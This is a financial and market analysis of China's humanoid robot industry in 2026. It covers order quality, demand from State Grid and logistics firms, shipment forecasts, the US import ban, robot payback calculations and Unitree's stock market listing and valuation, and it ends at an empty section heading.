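Even a paid order may not reflect real demand. The data supplier who told Caijing about a sale without goods also described deals in which money passes through three or four companies and returns to where it started, leaving each with an order on its books. In another scheme, the parties write a 1 million yuan contract for equipment worth about 600,000 yuan, and the seller returns the difference by another route. Caijing's source is anonymous and nobody knows how common such deals are, but they are a good reason to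 check whether a customer is using the robots as well as whether it has paid.

### UBTech's U1

Orders for UBTech's U1, part of a product line for companionship, education and entertainment, far exceed planned deliveries. On 30 June 2026 the company announced that online and offline orders had reached 13,361, as Hang Ying (杭莹, 2026) reports in *上半年中国人形机器人出货量已超过4万台，广东贡献量如何？*, an article for the news site of Guangzhou's Yangcheng Evening News. In late August, UBTech's chief financial officer said the company would try to deliver 1,500 to 2,000 within the year, according to Gao. Those deliveries would fill 11 to 15% of the orders announced in June.

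Flooding at the Liuzhou plant that makes the U1 helps to explain the slow deliveries and is unrelated to demand for the robot. But reserving one required only a refundable deposit of 3,000 yuan. Even if every order came with a deposit, UBTech would have received about 40 million yuan.

The orders therefore show that many people are interested, but not how many will pay the full price. The share of early customers who complete their purchase when UBTech offers them a robot would be much better evidence. In November the car dealer Yongda ordered 400 U1 Pro robots to guide customers around its showrooms, with delivery planned for this year. An order from a named business is more convincing than a refundable reservation. If UBTech delivers all 400 on time, they will make up at least a fifth of the year's planned U1 deliveries.

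Hang also reports that Leju signed an international order for more than 10,000 robots on 20 August. That is more than 15 times the 650 robots that Counterpoint estimates Leju shipped in the first half of 2026. Leju and its partner Dongfang Precision have a production line that can finish a robot every 30 minutes. At that rate, 10,000 robots would take about 625 eight-hour days, or 250 days if the line ran for 20 hours a day. The article does not name the buyer or give a delivery schedule, and until Leju does, the order is better treated as a target than as a sale.

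### The evidence of real demand

China's State Grid, one of the world's largest electricity companies, has placed a 6.8-billion-yuan order for humanoid, two-armed and other robots, according to The Business Times. This is 3.7 times the value of all humanoid purchases Huang found in 17 months of tenders. Only part of the money will be spent on humanoids, and the newspaper does not say how much.

Unlike a data centre with no customers for its data, State Grid has a use for robots after it buys them. A strict reading of the tender figures would count its order as government-linked demand because the company is state-owned, but it has high-voltage equipment to inspect across the country, and the work can be dangerous for people. At the World Robot Conference, the Beijing robot developer X-Humanoid showed its Tien Kung 3.0 checking electrical cabinets for faults. An X-Humanoid representative told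 Global Times that the company's robots, linked to State Grid's own language model, can read work orders and inspect cabinets, and that they already do so at model sites in several provinces.

Parcel sorting is the clearest case outside the electricity industry. Xinhua reports that the start-up RobotEra has robots at more than ten logistics centres, where they pick up parcels of different shapes from a conveyor and turn them over. Sheng Zhong, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, told The Business Times that China Post and the courier SF Express are also deploying humanoids. AgiBot has put groups of its G2 robots on production lines at the electronics manufacturer Longcheer and the car parts maker Joyson, according to Counterpoint. UBTech has raised its 2026 shipment target for its industrial Walker S robots to 5,000, up from between 2,000 and 3,000.

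Sheng thinks the industry is moving from demonstrations to commercial use but is still at an early stage. Customers usually need several months to test a robot, so she expects trials that began in the first half of 2026 to lead to purchases starting in the second half. To check this, Wang Feili, an analyst at UBS Securities, advises in the World Journal watching whether the same customer buys again after a trial of three to six months. On that timeline, evidence on the trials of early 2026 should be available by now, but companies have published many more first orders than repeat orders. Repeat orders will depend partly on whether the robots save their buyers money.

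Consumers are a smaller source of demand, but they are spending their own money. The World Journal's *全球人形機器人 中包辦97%產量* cites a report by China's commerce ministry that sales of embodied AI robots on major online platforms rose 95.1% in July. Many of these buyers probably want a toy or a teaching aid. Such sales can support a company like Noetix, which makes Bumi, but they are weak evidence that households will pay for a robot that does housework.

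### Forecasts to 2030

Forecasters agree that shipments will multiply, but their totals are far apart.

| Forecaster | Covers | 2026 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | China | About 28,000 | 446,000 |
| SAG | World | About 60,000 | 500,000 |
| IDC | World | No figure given | Over 750,000 |

Morgan Stanley's figures come from Fortune (2026) and a news item on the Shanghai Stock Exchange's website (2026). The bank counts only sales to outside customers in its 2030 forecast, leaving out prototypes, trials before an order and robots that makers use themselves. The bank's figure for 2026 already looks low, because SAG estimates that Chinese customers accounted for more than 85% of world demand in the first half, which would be over 16,000 robots. SAG's forecast may be too high, because shipments in the second half would have to be more than twice those in the first. Counterpoint expects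 just over 50,000 for the year.

Growth from 60,000 robots in 2026 to 500,000 in 2030 would average about 70% a year. This is much slower than the recent pace, but early growth came mostly from universities, performers and data centres. Counterpoint expects service and industrial work to become the main source of growth over the next five years. The forecasts therefore depend on robots becoming good enough for jobs that few of them do now. In April, IDC forecast shipments of more than 510,000 in 2030, and a few months later it raised that figure by nearly half.

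Estimates of the market's value differ even more. Morgan Stanley expects China's humanoid market to grow from $2 billion in 2026 to $15 billion in 2030, or about $34,000 per robot. The Chinese Institute of Electronics expects 870 billion yuan (about $128 billion) in 2030, according to Xinhua. At Morgan Stanley's average price, China would have to buy 3.8 million humanoids that year, five times as many as IDC expects for the whole world. The institute may include services or parts in its estimate, but the figure is too far from the others to justify any company's share price.

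Even if Morgan Stanley's forecast is right, investors have little room for error. The 20 Chinese companies valued above 10 billion yuan would need combined sales of roughly $19 billion in 2031 to justify their valuations on the assumptions used earlier. If China's humanoid market kept growing at the bank's rate for another year, it would reach about $25 billion. The 20 companies would need sales equal to about three-quarters of that, while competing with more than 100 other makers. Exports and sales of other kinds of robot would help them reach the total.

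### The American import ban

Exports became harder in late July 2026, when the United States banned imports of new Chinese humanoid and four-legged robots and some related parts. It cited national security and cybersecurity risks, according to UDN's *大陸人形機器人占全球出貨逾97% 智元超車宇樹登市占第一*.

The ban's immediate effect on most makers is small. By SAG's figures, Chinese companies made about 18,500 of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, and Chinese customers took at least 16,200. That leaves about 2,300 for all other countries, only some of which went to the United States. Unitree probably has more to lose than most makers, because research and education provide most of its humanoid revenue and American laboratories use its robots. If the ban applies only to new models, those laboratories may be able to keep buying older ones for a while, but the older models will become less useful as the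 technology advances.

The ban does more damage to the long-term forecasts. American wages are much higher than Chinese ones, so a robot that is too expensive for a factory in Guangdong might still save money in Ohio. Chinese makers can no longer count on American customers to buy their new robots, and will have to rely more on buyers in China and other countries. CAICT's researchers expect the industry to turn to foreign markets after its next phase of growth. By then, American companies will have had several years to develop their own robots without Chinese competition in the United States.

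Chinese parts makers could also lose sales, depending on which components the ban covers. Orders from American humanoid companies could have filled part of the large capacity that some of these suppliers have planned.

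## What a robot costs to put to work

Unlike a university laboratory, a factory has to compare a robot with the people who already do the job. The robot's total cost of ownership includes the purchase price, installation, data collection, model training, maintenance, staff, and lost production when it breaks down.

Tong Xin reports that CAICT's researchers estimate the machine itself makes up 40 to 60% of the total cost of putting a robot to work. They also estimate that operating and maintaining one wheeled or two-legged humanoid costs 500,000 to 700,000 yuan a year, far more than an employer pays for most workers. If that covers only running costs, hardly any factory job in China would justify a humanoid, but the figure may include other costs.

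### What the buyer pays for

Before the robot can start work, the factory may have to rearrange a workstation and connect the robot to its production software. Engineers then train the robot's model for that job.

Technicians can be a large expense once the robot is working. Guanchao Xinxiaofei's *“不想打工”的人形机器人，在仓库里吃灰* (2026), an article by a Chinese business outlet, reports that early projects may need almost one technician per robot, while one technician at a mature site can look after several dozen. If a technician costs 200,000 yuan a year (an illustrative figure), having each one maintain 30 robots instead of one cuts the annual cost per robot to about 7,000 yuan.

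Batteries also wear out. *换电模式会催生一个比机器人本体更大规模的生意* (2026), an opinion column on TMTPost, estimates that a robot working around the clock needs up to 12 charged packs a day. If it rotates three packs, each goes through three or four full cycles a day and lasts two to three years.

The columnist notes that CAICT's report does not break down the costs beyond the machine, and Tong Xin does not itemise the yearly figure either. If the yearly figure covers only upkeep, it is hard to reconcile with CAICT's other figure, which puts the machine at 40 to 60% of the total cost. UBTech's full-size humanoids sold for about 760,000 yuan each in 2025. At that share, all the other costs over the robot's life come to between 510,000 and 1.14 million yuan, or roughly one to two years of upkeep at CAICT's rate. A factory would presumably want to keep the robot longer than that.

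The figures fit better if the yearly cost includes a share of the purchase price. The same robot would then cost 1.27 to 1.9 million yuan in total, or 420,000 to 630,000 a year over three years. The yearly figure may instead describe small pilot projects, where each robot has its own technician. Either way, it is probably too high as a running cost for a large, settled deployment, so the calculation below also uses a lower figure.

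### The payback calculation

The payback period is the time a machine takes to save as much as it cost:

Payback in years = upfront cost ÷ (yearly labour cost saved − yearly running cost)

PwC's *2026年智能机器人产业发展白皮书* (2026), a white paper on the Chinese robot industry, puts the price of a conventional welding robot with basic installation at 150,000 to 300,000 yuan, and maintenance, energy and operating staff at 30,000 to 50,000 yuan a year. A welder costs an employer 120,000 to 150,000 yuan a year, including social insurance and benefits. At the midpoint of each range, the robot costs 225,000 yuan and saves 95,000 yuan a year on one shift, so it pays for itself in about 2.4 years. On two shifts, it does so in about one year.

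The yearly labour cost a humanoid saves is the number of shifts it works, times its speed relative to a person, times the yearly cost of one worker. China's National Bureau of Statistics put the average manufacturing wage at about 104,000 yuan in 2023, in the category that covers state-owned, foreign-funded and joint-stock employers. If social insurance and housing contributions add 30%, a worker costs about 135,000 yuan a year, the middle of PwC's range for a welder.

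Customers bought about 1,200 humanoids for production work in the first half of 2026, for $78 million in total, according to Frost & Sullivan figures cited in HK01's *泡沫破裂？*. That works out to an average of around $65,000 (435,000 yuan) each.

The table is based on assumed costs of 400,000 yuan for the machine, 200,000 for installation and training, and 100,000 a year for operation. Over three years, the machine would account for 44% of the total, which is within CAICT's range.

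| Shifts per day | Payback at full human speed | Payback at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 17 years | Never |
| Two | 3.5 years | 17 years |
| Three | 2 years | 5.9 years |

At half speed on one shift, the robot saves 67,500 yuan a year in labour but costs 100,000 yuan to run, so the factory would lose money even if it got the machine free. Private manufacturers paid workers only about 72,000 yuan on average in 2023. Adding the same 30% brings the cost of a worker to about 94,000 yuan, which is still less than the robot's running costs, so at that wage the robot would lose money on one shift even at full speed.

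If upkeep costs 500,000 yuan a year, CAICT's figure, the robot would never pay for itself in any of the cases in the table. A robot that matched a person's speed on all three shifts would save 405,000 yuan a year, so it would have to work at least 23% faster than a person just to cover its upkeep.

The 17-year entries also amount to "never", because the machine will not last that long. Guanchao Xinxiaofei gives Figure AI's Figure 02 humanoid an expected service life of two to three years. Two of them loaded more than 90,000 metal parts over 11 months at a BMW plant, but together they ran for only about 1,250 hours, or 114 hours a month, compared with about 174 for one full-time worker.

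If the two robots matched a person's speed, they replaced about $40,000 of labour a year at local wages of roughly $29 an hour. Each robot cost $200,000 to $300,000 by industry estimates, so payback would take 10 to 15 years even with no running costs. Figure's own staff maintained the robots on site, so BMW avoided an expense that a normal customer would have. However, this was a trial with early machines, and the test schedule may have limited their hours.

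UBTech's chairman, Zhou Jian, said that its robots' efficiency in structured handling jobs rose from 30% of a worker's at the start of 2025 to about 45% by the end of it. In August 2026 he put it at 60%, and at 80% in some jobs. UBTech took these measurements itself, at workstations that engineers had carefully tuned. Working three shifts, the robot in the table would pay for itself in 4.2 years at 60% efficiency and in 2.7 years at 80%. Zhou also said that core customers had bought again, but management described those repeat orders as small validation batches of a few dozen robots.

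### What a two-year payback would take

An investor told Gao Ze in an interview that factory owners will wait about two years at most for a robot to pay for itself. The investor had turned down a maker of power-inspection robots despite an excellent demonstration. Each robot cost several hundred thousand yuan and replaced two inspectors, and customers calculated that it would take five or six years to pay for itself. If the robot cost 500,000 yuan and each inspector cost 135,000 yuan a year, that payback period implies running costs of about 180,000 yuan a year. Without running costs, it would have paid for itself in under two years.

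PwC, drawing on a brokerage report, estimates that a robot must cost around 100,000 yuan and work as efficiently as a person to pay for itself in two years. On one shift, it would save 270,000 yuan in labour over that time, leaving 170,000 after the purchase price. The factory could spend 70,000 of that on installation and training and 50,000 a year on running costs. In the example above, installation and training cost 200,000 yuan and running costs are 100,000 a year, so both would have to fall along with the price of the machine.

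Running a robot for longer hours is the easiest improvement for a factory that already works at night, though it doesn't help one with only a single shift of work. A second shift saves another 135,000 yuan without another robot. Gao Ze's investor sets a simpler target, a total cost below a year and a half of a worker's wages, and expects general-purpose humanoids to take at least five more years to enter factories in large numbers.

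Large buyers already choose robots other than humanoids. State Grid plans to buy about 8,000 four-legged or two-armed robots and only 500 humanoids, according to Shen Li (沈砺, 2026), in *具身机器人的万亿狂欢，在等待工厂的一张复购单*. Its 6.8-billion-yuan order is therefore much weaker evidence of demand for humanoids than its size suggests.

### How the sellers try to earn money

CAICT's researchers distinguish several business models, which Yicai's *具身智能融资降温* (2026) summarises. Data sales are the closest to covering their costs. Developers of AI models earn money indirectly, by charging more for a robot that contains the model, selling subscriptions or tying customers to their other products. Robot makers sell and rent out their machines. Complete solutions, in which a supplier takes responsibility for making the robot do a job, are at an early stage. The researchers conclude that most of these businesses have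 shown they can grow, but not that they can make a profit.

Their judgement on data probably applies better to suppliers with cheap recording methods than to the training centres CAICT criticised in its August study. But even a profitable data supplier depends on customers who may not be profitable.

*具身智能的钱，正在自己转圈* (2026) is a Huxiu interview with Keji Xiangzi, a salesman who co-founded a company that supplies robot developers. He says suppliers of data, tools and computing power earn most of their income from robot companies, which pay them with money raised from investors. He therefore looks at whether the final customer pays from its research budget or its production budget, because a production manager has to show a saving, while a research department can buy one robot to learn from it.

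Subscriptions would give sellers a steadier income. Yunji, which makes service robots, increased its subscriber count by 925% in a year and its revenue from AI software and related systems by 57.3%, but it still loses money. Rental also makes it easier for customers to try a robot. But the owner keeps the risk that the robot will lose its value, so a maker that rents out its own robots may report growing deployments while its losses build up.

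Prices for old robots show how large that risk is. Guanchao Xinxiaofei reports that older engineering prototypes, bought for 300,000 to 800,000 yuan in 2024 and 2025, now sell for 30,000 to 60,000. CAICT's researchers say the daily rent for a robot used in performances has fallen 80 to 90% from about 20,000 yuan in early 2025.

At the old rate, 13 days of bookings would have paid for a robot at Unitree's average 2024 price. At 2,000 to 4,000 yuan a day, paying off a robot bought at the 2025 average price takes 42 to 83 days of bookings. With ten bookings a month, that is only four to eight months, not counting wages, transport and repairs. Renting out robots to perform can still be a decent business for owners who bought recently and find enough bookings, but those who paid the old prices may never recover their money.

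### Similar products and lower prices

JRJ reports that the number of new products at the World Robot Conference rose from 123 in 2025 to 311 in 2026. This is only a rough sign of competition, because it covers one trade fair and all kinds of robot. But many companies start from the same open models and can buy similar joints and sensors. In September, the venture investor Zhu Xiaohu asked an audience at Peking University which of China's 200-odd humanoid companies could not make a robot that dances or boxes.

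A customer who sees little difference between two robots has good reason to choose the cheaper one. The other maker then has to cut its price or lose the sale, and prices can fall until they barely cover the cost of building the robots, leaving little to pay researchers and sales staff. In a mature industry, losses would force some makers to stop cutting prices, but companies with plenty of investors' money can keep selling at a loss for years.

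Unitree's average humanoid price fell from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 260,400 in 2024 and 166,400 in 2025, a drop of 72% in two years. Part of the drop is probably due to a shift towards smaller models. Unitree could also afford to charge less. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making its products, was about 60% in 2025, and its adjusted net profit was 591 million yuan.

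Unitree's profit has since fallen while its sales have grown. In the first half of 2026, revenue rose 48.5% and adjusted profit fell 19.3%, according to Morgan Shangyan. In the third quarter, revenue rose 69.9% and net profit fell 17.4%, OhmyNews reports. Research spending explains the lower profit better than a price war does. Unitree spent about 170 million yuan more on research in the first three quarters than a year earlier, roughly twice the fall in profit.

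UBTech earned a gross margin of 54.6% on its full-size humanoids in 2025, according to HK01, but the company as a whole lost 703 million yuan. At that margin, a robot that sells for 760,000 yuan costs about 345,000 yuan to make. Even if UBTech sold it at cost, the price would be more than three times what PwC considers necessary.

Gross margins can also leave out much of the cost of making a robot useful. Gao Ze's investor examined a company whose margin fell from more than 40% at the factory gate to less than 20% after installation and maintenance. JPMorgan's analysts warned that the price cuts they expect could squeeze profits and lead to a deflationary spiral, according to VietTimes' *Robot hình người Trung Quốc bị nghi “thổi phồng” doanh thu* (2026). They were especially doubtful about companies that make only hardware and have no recurring revenue.

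### Whether cheaper robots would create a mass market

People who expect the industry to grow welcome the same price cuts. *10万级量产将至 商业化元年开启*, a January report in the China Securities Journal (Ren Mingjie, Zheng Cuiying and Zhou Xinyi, 2026), lists falling costs as one of the main forces behind rising sales. Larger orders let makers spread their fixed costs and bargain with suppliers, which allows further price cuts and attracts more customers. Unitree's shipments rose from a few hundred humanoids to more than 5,500 as its average price fell.

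William Blair's *the sub 10 dollar hourly wage financial modeling for the humanoid workforce* applies this argument to factories. The American investment bank expects mass production to cut the cost of a humanoid from $100,000 to $20,000–$30,000, and the cost of operating one to below $10 an hour by the early 2030s. An American car worker costs about three times as much. But at 135,000 yuan a year, a Chinese worker costs about $9.70 an hour, so a robot at $10 an hour would only break even in China. The savings would mostly be in American factories, which can no longer import new Chinese models.

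*How Much Does a Humanoid Robot Cost?* (Gonzales, 2026) reports list prices from about $4,900 to $100,000 in August. The cheapest model costs around 33,000 yuan, a third of the price in PwC's estimate, but factories are not buying it in large numbers to replace workers, because it cannot do their jobs. Factories need a robot that is both cheap and capable, but humanoids for production work cost about $67,000 on average in 2025 and almost the same in the first half of 2026.

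PwC reports that the cost of one type of joint gear has been falling by more than 16% a year. If the cost of a whole robot fell by 16% a year, a 400,000-yuan machine would take about eight years to reach 100,000. Bank of America, cited by PwC, forecasts a similar figure of 100,000 to 120,000 yuan between 2030 and 2035. Hands may keep the price high. Morgan Stanley puts them at 17.2% of the parts cost of Tesla's Optimus, and HK01 argues that higher volume will not make hands cheaper the way it did batteries and solar panels, because workers have to fit motors, sensors and wiring into a very small space and then calibrate them.

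Falling prices can also delay sales. The robot in the table saves 35,000 yuan a year on one shift at full speed. If its 400,000-yuan price is about to fall by 16%, or 64,000 yuan, the factory saves more by waiting a year than by buying now.

Lower prices also raise the number of robots that companies must sell to justify their valuations. If each robot sold for 100,000 yuan, the 20 most valuable Chinese robotics companies would have to sell 1.26 million in 2031 to reach the 126 billion yuan of sales calculated earlier. That is far more than IDC expects the whole world to buy in 2030. The companies would have to make up much of the shortfall with sales of software, maintenance and other services.

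## Unitree's stock market listing and its effect on other companies

Venture funds cannot wait indefinitely for robot sales to catch up with valuations, because a typical fund has about ten years to invest its backers' money and return it. Start-ups that lose money pay no dividends, so the fund has to sell its shares to get its money back. It can sell to another private investor or to a company willing to take over the start-up, but the largest gains usually come from a stock market listing.

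JAKA Robotics, a maker of robot arms, had raised more than 1.4 billion yuan from investors including SoftBank's Vision Fund, and it applied to list in Shanghai in 2023. The exchange cancelled its hearing in August 2025, and JAKA later withdrew the application, as Tang Weike (唐唯珂, 2026) reports in *一波三折！迈瑞医疗供应商节卡机器人科创板IPO折戟*. Officials had questioned why JAKA had started booking revenue when customers signed for a robot rather than when they accepted it. A private equity investor told Tang that JAKA's shareholders could wait for another listing attempt or sell privately, probably at a discount.

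Unitree's early investors did far better, at least on paper. UDN reports that HongShan had invested about 102 million yuan since 2019 and held shares worth some 22.4 billion after the debut, about 220 times as much. Meituan had invested 420 million and held shares worth 30.4 billion. A fund that split its money equally among 100 start-ups would more than double it with one return like HongShan's, even if it lost everything on the other 99. Unitree's early investors could not sell yet, because Chinese company law makes shareholders who bought before a listing wait a year.

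Funds with stakes in other robot companies could hope for similar gains and quote Unitree's price to new investors. Reuters' *Unitree surges in Shanghai debut, a milestone for China's humanoid robotics sector* (2026) described the debut as likely to influence rivals' planned listings, although most of these rivals, unlike Unitree, lose money. But Wang Huadong of Matrix Partners, another of Unitree's early backers, said that a cluster of listings by leading companies would probably mark the peak of the cycle, according to Chaoyong AI.

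### From 150.80 yuan to 1,100

On 19 August 2026 Unitree became the first humanoid robot maker to list in mainland China. It listed on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies, after selling 40.4 million new shares, a tenth of the company, at 150.80 yuan each. The sale raised 6.1 billion yuan ($904 million) and valued Unitree at about 61 billion yuan, according to The Business Times' *Unitree Robotics surges 629% after US$904 million Shanghai IPO*. Global Times' *Unitree set for STAR Market listing on August 19* (2026) gives the issue price as 219.23 times earnings.

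This ratio divides a company's market value by its yearly profit. Trading opened at 1,100 yuan, and since the profit had not changed, the ratio rose in proportion to the price:

219.23 × 1,100 ÷ 150.80 ≈ 1,600

| Date (2026) | Price (yuan) | Market value (billion yuan) | Multiple of 2025 net profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue price | 150.80 | 61 | 219 |
| 19 August, opening | 1,100 | 445 | 1,600 |
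| 19 August, close | 845 | 342 | 1,230 |
| 15 October, low | 404.03 | 163 | 590 |
| 6 November | 656.62 | 266 | 950 |
| 10 November, high | 809 | 327 | 1,180 |
| 1 December, close | About 746 | 302 | 1,080 |

The October low and the 10 November high come from 东方财富网's *404.03元→809元！宇树科技18个交易日股价翻倍 市值重回3000亿元* (2026), and the 6 November price comes from City News Service. The last price combines two figures: the midday figure in Lin Ke's (林珂, 2026) *人形机器人第一股跌幅一度超9% 大跌事出有因？* and the day's closing fall of 8.04% in 联合早报's *中国管制腿式机器人相关物项出口 宇树股价一度大跌9%*.

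The shares also swung widely between these dates. On 23 November they rose more than 10% in a morning to 651.89 yuan, according to Lu Xiangyong (卢祥勇, 2026) in *持续拉升，宇树科技涨超10%，市值超2600亿元*. A week later they were above 800 yuan. They fell on 1 December because China had announced that exporters of some legged robots would need licences. CNA's *China imposes export controls on certain robots, Unitree shares plunge* reports that Citi's analysts estimate 40% of Unitree's revenue comes from overseas.

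On 1 December, 200 shares bought at the opening price for 220,000 yuan were worth about 149,000 yuan. An investor who won one lot of 500 shares at the issue price had paid 75,400 yuan for shares that were worth about 373,000 yuan on the same day.

### What Unitree sells and earns

Unitree's revenue rose from 393 million yuan in 2024 to 1.7 billion in 2025. Its net profit in 2025 was 278 million yuan, reduced by a large one-off charge for share awards. On the adjusted profit of 591 million yuan, the issue price was about 103 times earnings and the opening price about 750 times. These multiples are fairer than the 219 and 1,600 based on unadjusted net profit, though 750 is still extraordinary.

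Unitree's revenue rose 55.7% to 1.82 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, according to Zhang Yaqi's (张雅琦, 2026) *宇树科技Q3营收同比增长69.93%，扣非净利润下降17.42%，研发费用激增249.58%*. Net profit rose 270.5% to 387 million yuan, but only because the share charge had reduced the figure a year earlier. Without one-off items, profit fell 18.8% to 349 million yuan. The Standard's *Unitree's quarterly revenue surges 70pc in test for China's robotics sector* reports that Unitree earned 113 million yuan in the third quarter, half of the 224 million that analysts had forecast.

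Selling costs also tripled to 230 million yuan, an increase almost as large as the one in research. Production costs rose 78%, faster than revenue, so the gross margin fell from about 60% to 54%. Unitree's inventory of parts and unsold robots grew from 368 million yuan at the end of 2025 to just over 1 billion. That makes sense for a company preparing for large orders, but it would become a problem if they did not arrive.

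### The profit that would justify the price

When Unitree listed, Chinese general equipment manufacturers, the category it belongs to, traded at an average of 38.56 times earnings. To be worth 445 billion yuan at that multiple, Unitree would have to earn about 11.5 billion yuan a year, nearly 20 times its adjusted profit for 2025.

Unitree's adjusted profit was about 19% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. At that margin, it would need sales of about 60 billion yuan to make a profit of 11.5 billion. Morgan Stanley expects China's humanoid market to reach about 100 billion yuan in 2030. Unitree would need a very large part of that market, though less than 60%, because it also sells robot dogs and exports.

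To justify its 1 December price at the average multiple, Unitree would need a profit of 7.8 billion yuan and, at the same margin, sales of about 41 billion yuan. Those figures assume that investors want no return in the meantime. If they want 15% a year for five years, Unitree's value has to double, and so does the profit it needs. A growing company can reasonably trade above the average multiple, but Unitree's multiple in five years will depend on the growth investors still expect then, which may be lower.

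### Why the first-day price jumped

At most 40 million of Unitree's 404 million shares could trade on the first day, because shareholders from before the listing could not sell yet. The market value of 445 billion yuan is the opening price multiplied by all 404 million shares.

Small investors bid more than 7.07 trillion yuan for the few Unitree shares available, exceeding the total that the memory chip maker CXMT had attracted in July. Only 0.0181% of the bids succeeded, or about one in 5,500. Such totals exaggerate the money behind the bids, since small investors in China pay only if they are allotted shares. Most applicants who still wanted shares had to buy them from those who had received some, at whatever price those holders would accept.

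The issue price was low because Chinese regulators discourage expensive listings, to protect small investors from losses, and expect companies to justify the price by comparison with similar ones. When the market is optimistic, shares priced this way jump as soon as trading begins. The STAR Market does not limit daily price moves during a new share's first five trading days and limits them to 20% afterwards, as Lu Shiwen (盧詩文, 2026) explains in *宇樹科技上市9個交易日股價近乎「腰斬」 市值蒸發逾2100億*.

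Reuters puts the average first-day rise for new Chinese listings in 2026 at 279%. A rise of that size would have taken Unitree's shares to about 572 yuan. They closed at 845, so an average debut would have produced roughly three-fifths of the gain. Unitree's fame and the lack of other humanoid makers listed on the mainland probably account for much of the rest. Yan Kai, a partner at the venture firm Ivy Capital, told Reuters that the price was "dictated by political and economic considerations, rather than valuation models".

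The jump is therefore weak evidence that Unitree is worth seven times its issue price, and the later fall is weak evidence that its business got worse. 联合早报's *宇树科技上市11个交易日 股价较首日高点腰斩* reports that the state-run Securities Daily made the second point in August, arguing that nobody should judge the industry's future by a short-term price chart. The same applies to the rebound, when the price doubled in 18 trading days even though Unitree reported lower quarterly profit during that time. A better test will begin in August 2027, when venture funds and other early shareholders can start selling several times as many shares as Unitree issued.

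### JPMorgan's change of mind

JPMorgan's analysts wrote in August that mass production appeared close. They forecast worldwide shipments of 1.75 million humanoids in 2030, more than twice IDC's figure.

In late September, JPMorgan's analysts published a more cautious 30-page report. They rated Unitree "underweight", which advises investors to hold less of a share than its weight in the market, and set a target price of 300 yuan for December 2027. The shares were trading at 450 yuan when the report came out, which valued the company at about 46 times the sales the bank expected in 2027. According to the World Journal's *宇樹股價1個月重摔59% 小摩估還會跌30%、喊減碼*, the analysts still liked the industry's long-term prospects and Unitree's hardware, but objected to the share price, which they thought already reflected perfect execution.

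VietTimes reports that the analysts also cut UBTech from "overweight" to "neutral", largely because of doubts about government-linked revenue. They argued more generally that better products alone would not lead customers to use robots on a large scale, and that building more machines would add little to productivity until the AI models improved.

On 26 October, JPMorgan upgraded Unitree two steps to "overweight" and raised its price target to 995 yuan. CNA's *China's Unitree Robotics shares surge over 60% in less than two weeks* links the upgrade to a statement by Wang Xingxing that a breakthrough in robot AI might come as early as 2027. This is a poor reason for so large a change because, according to Chaoyong AI, Wang had already given the same range of one to three years in August 2025.

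Zhang reports that JPMorgan raised its forecast of Unitree's humanoid sales in 2028 from 41,600 to 111,600, and its forecast of the company's world market share from 8% to 21%. The old and new forecasts both imply a world market of about 520,000 to 530,000 robots, so JPMorgan seems to have raised its estimate of Unitree's share and hardly changed its estimate of the market. This raises further doubts, because an earlier breakthrough would help Unitree's rivals too.

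The target also depends on which year's sales the bank uses. At 995 yuan, Unitree would be worth about 30 times the 13.4 billion yuan of sales the bank expects in 2028. The September target was also about 30 times sales, but for 2027. Applying that multiple to the 2027 sales implied by the new forecast would give a target of about 360 yuan.

### Other estimates of Unitree's value

Other analysts set most of their targets around the time of the listing. The figures for CCB International and Nomura come from UDN's *宇樹市值 一周減逾9500億*. CITIC Securities, the main underwriter, valued the whole company at 50.6 to 55.9 billion yuan, according to UDN's *宇樹科技衝刺IPO 機構：上市後估值超人民幣500億元*.

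| Analyst | Value per share (yuan) |
|---|---|
| CITIC Securities, before the listing | 125–138 |
| CCB International | 269 |
| JPMorgan, September | 300 |
| Nomura | 370 |
| JPMorgan, October | 995 |

The highest estimate is more than seven times the lowest. CITIC's range was below the issue price. CITIC assumed a 2026 profit of 630 to 700 million yuan, which Unitree could reach only if its fourth quarter was much better than its third. Nomura rated the shares a "buy" with a target far below the market price, presumably because the rating was meant for investors who could buy at 150.80.

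On 30 October, four days after JPMorgan's upgrade, the Japanese brokerage Daiwa lowered its forecast of global humanoid robot shipments to 54,000 in 2026 and 112,000 in 2027. JPMorgan expects Unitree alone to sell about as many in 2028 as Daiwa forecasts for the whole world in 2027. The two firms also disagree about UBTech, on which Daiwa remained positive.

Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, defended Unitree's spending in Global Times' *Unitree's post-IPO results show strong revenue growth* (2026), arguing that the industry must keep investing in research because it has not yet settled its main technical approaches. UDN quotes the Chinese economist Fu Peng as saying that Unitree is still essentially a venture capital investment after its listing. The description fits because buyers are paying for a technology that does not yet exist, though unlike venture investors they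 can sell on any trading day.

Kynge connects Unitree's debut with a fear that Beijing's ambitions for robots exceed the demand for them, and he expects worries about a bubble to last until humanoids reach their ChatGPT moment. The October rally fits his view, because the shares rose on a new guess about when that moment would come, not on new orders. On 21 October, after the shares had risen more than 30% in three sessions, Unitree warned shareholders that the technology and the demand for humanoids were still uncertain.

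### Robot companies listed in Hong Kong

By mid-August, more than 50 embodied AI companies had filed to list in Hong Kong and were still waiting to list, according to Chaoyong AI. The robot companies already trading there are a better guide for their backers than Unitree is.

| Company | Issue price (HK$) | Later price (HK$) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dobot, robot arms | 18.80 | 16.70 (6 November) | −11% |
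| Mech-Mind, robot vision and AI | 101.70 | 78.05 (low after listing) | −23% |
| Geekplus, warehouse robots | 16.80 | 6.40 (6 November) | −62% |
| Yunji, hotel robots | 9.56 | 2.68 (a year after listing) | −72% |

Unitree's fall cannot explain most of these losses. Geekplus peaked in January, seven months before Unitree listed. Dobot's shares had dropped more than 15% one morning the previous December, when early shareholders became free to sell. Geekplus also lost value while its revenue rose 25.3% and its new orders rose 35.5% in the first half of 2026. City News Service reports that Microintelligence postponed its listing shortly before the planned date in October, partly because of market conditions.

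Unitree's listing affects competitors more directly by increasing the company's cash, which rose from 1.4 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to 7.4 billion in September. William Xin, chairman of an investment firm, told Reuters that companies that list early can secure resources and last longer than their rivals. This advantage would matter most in a price war.

### The tighter review of listings

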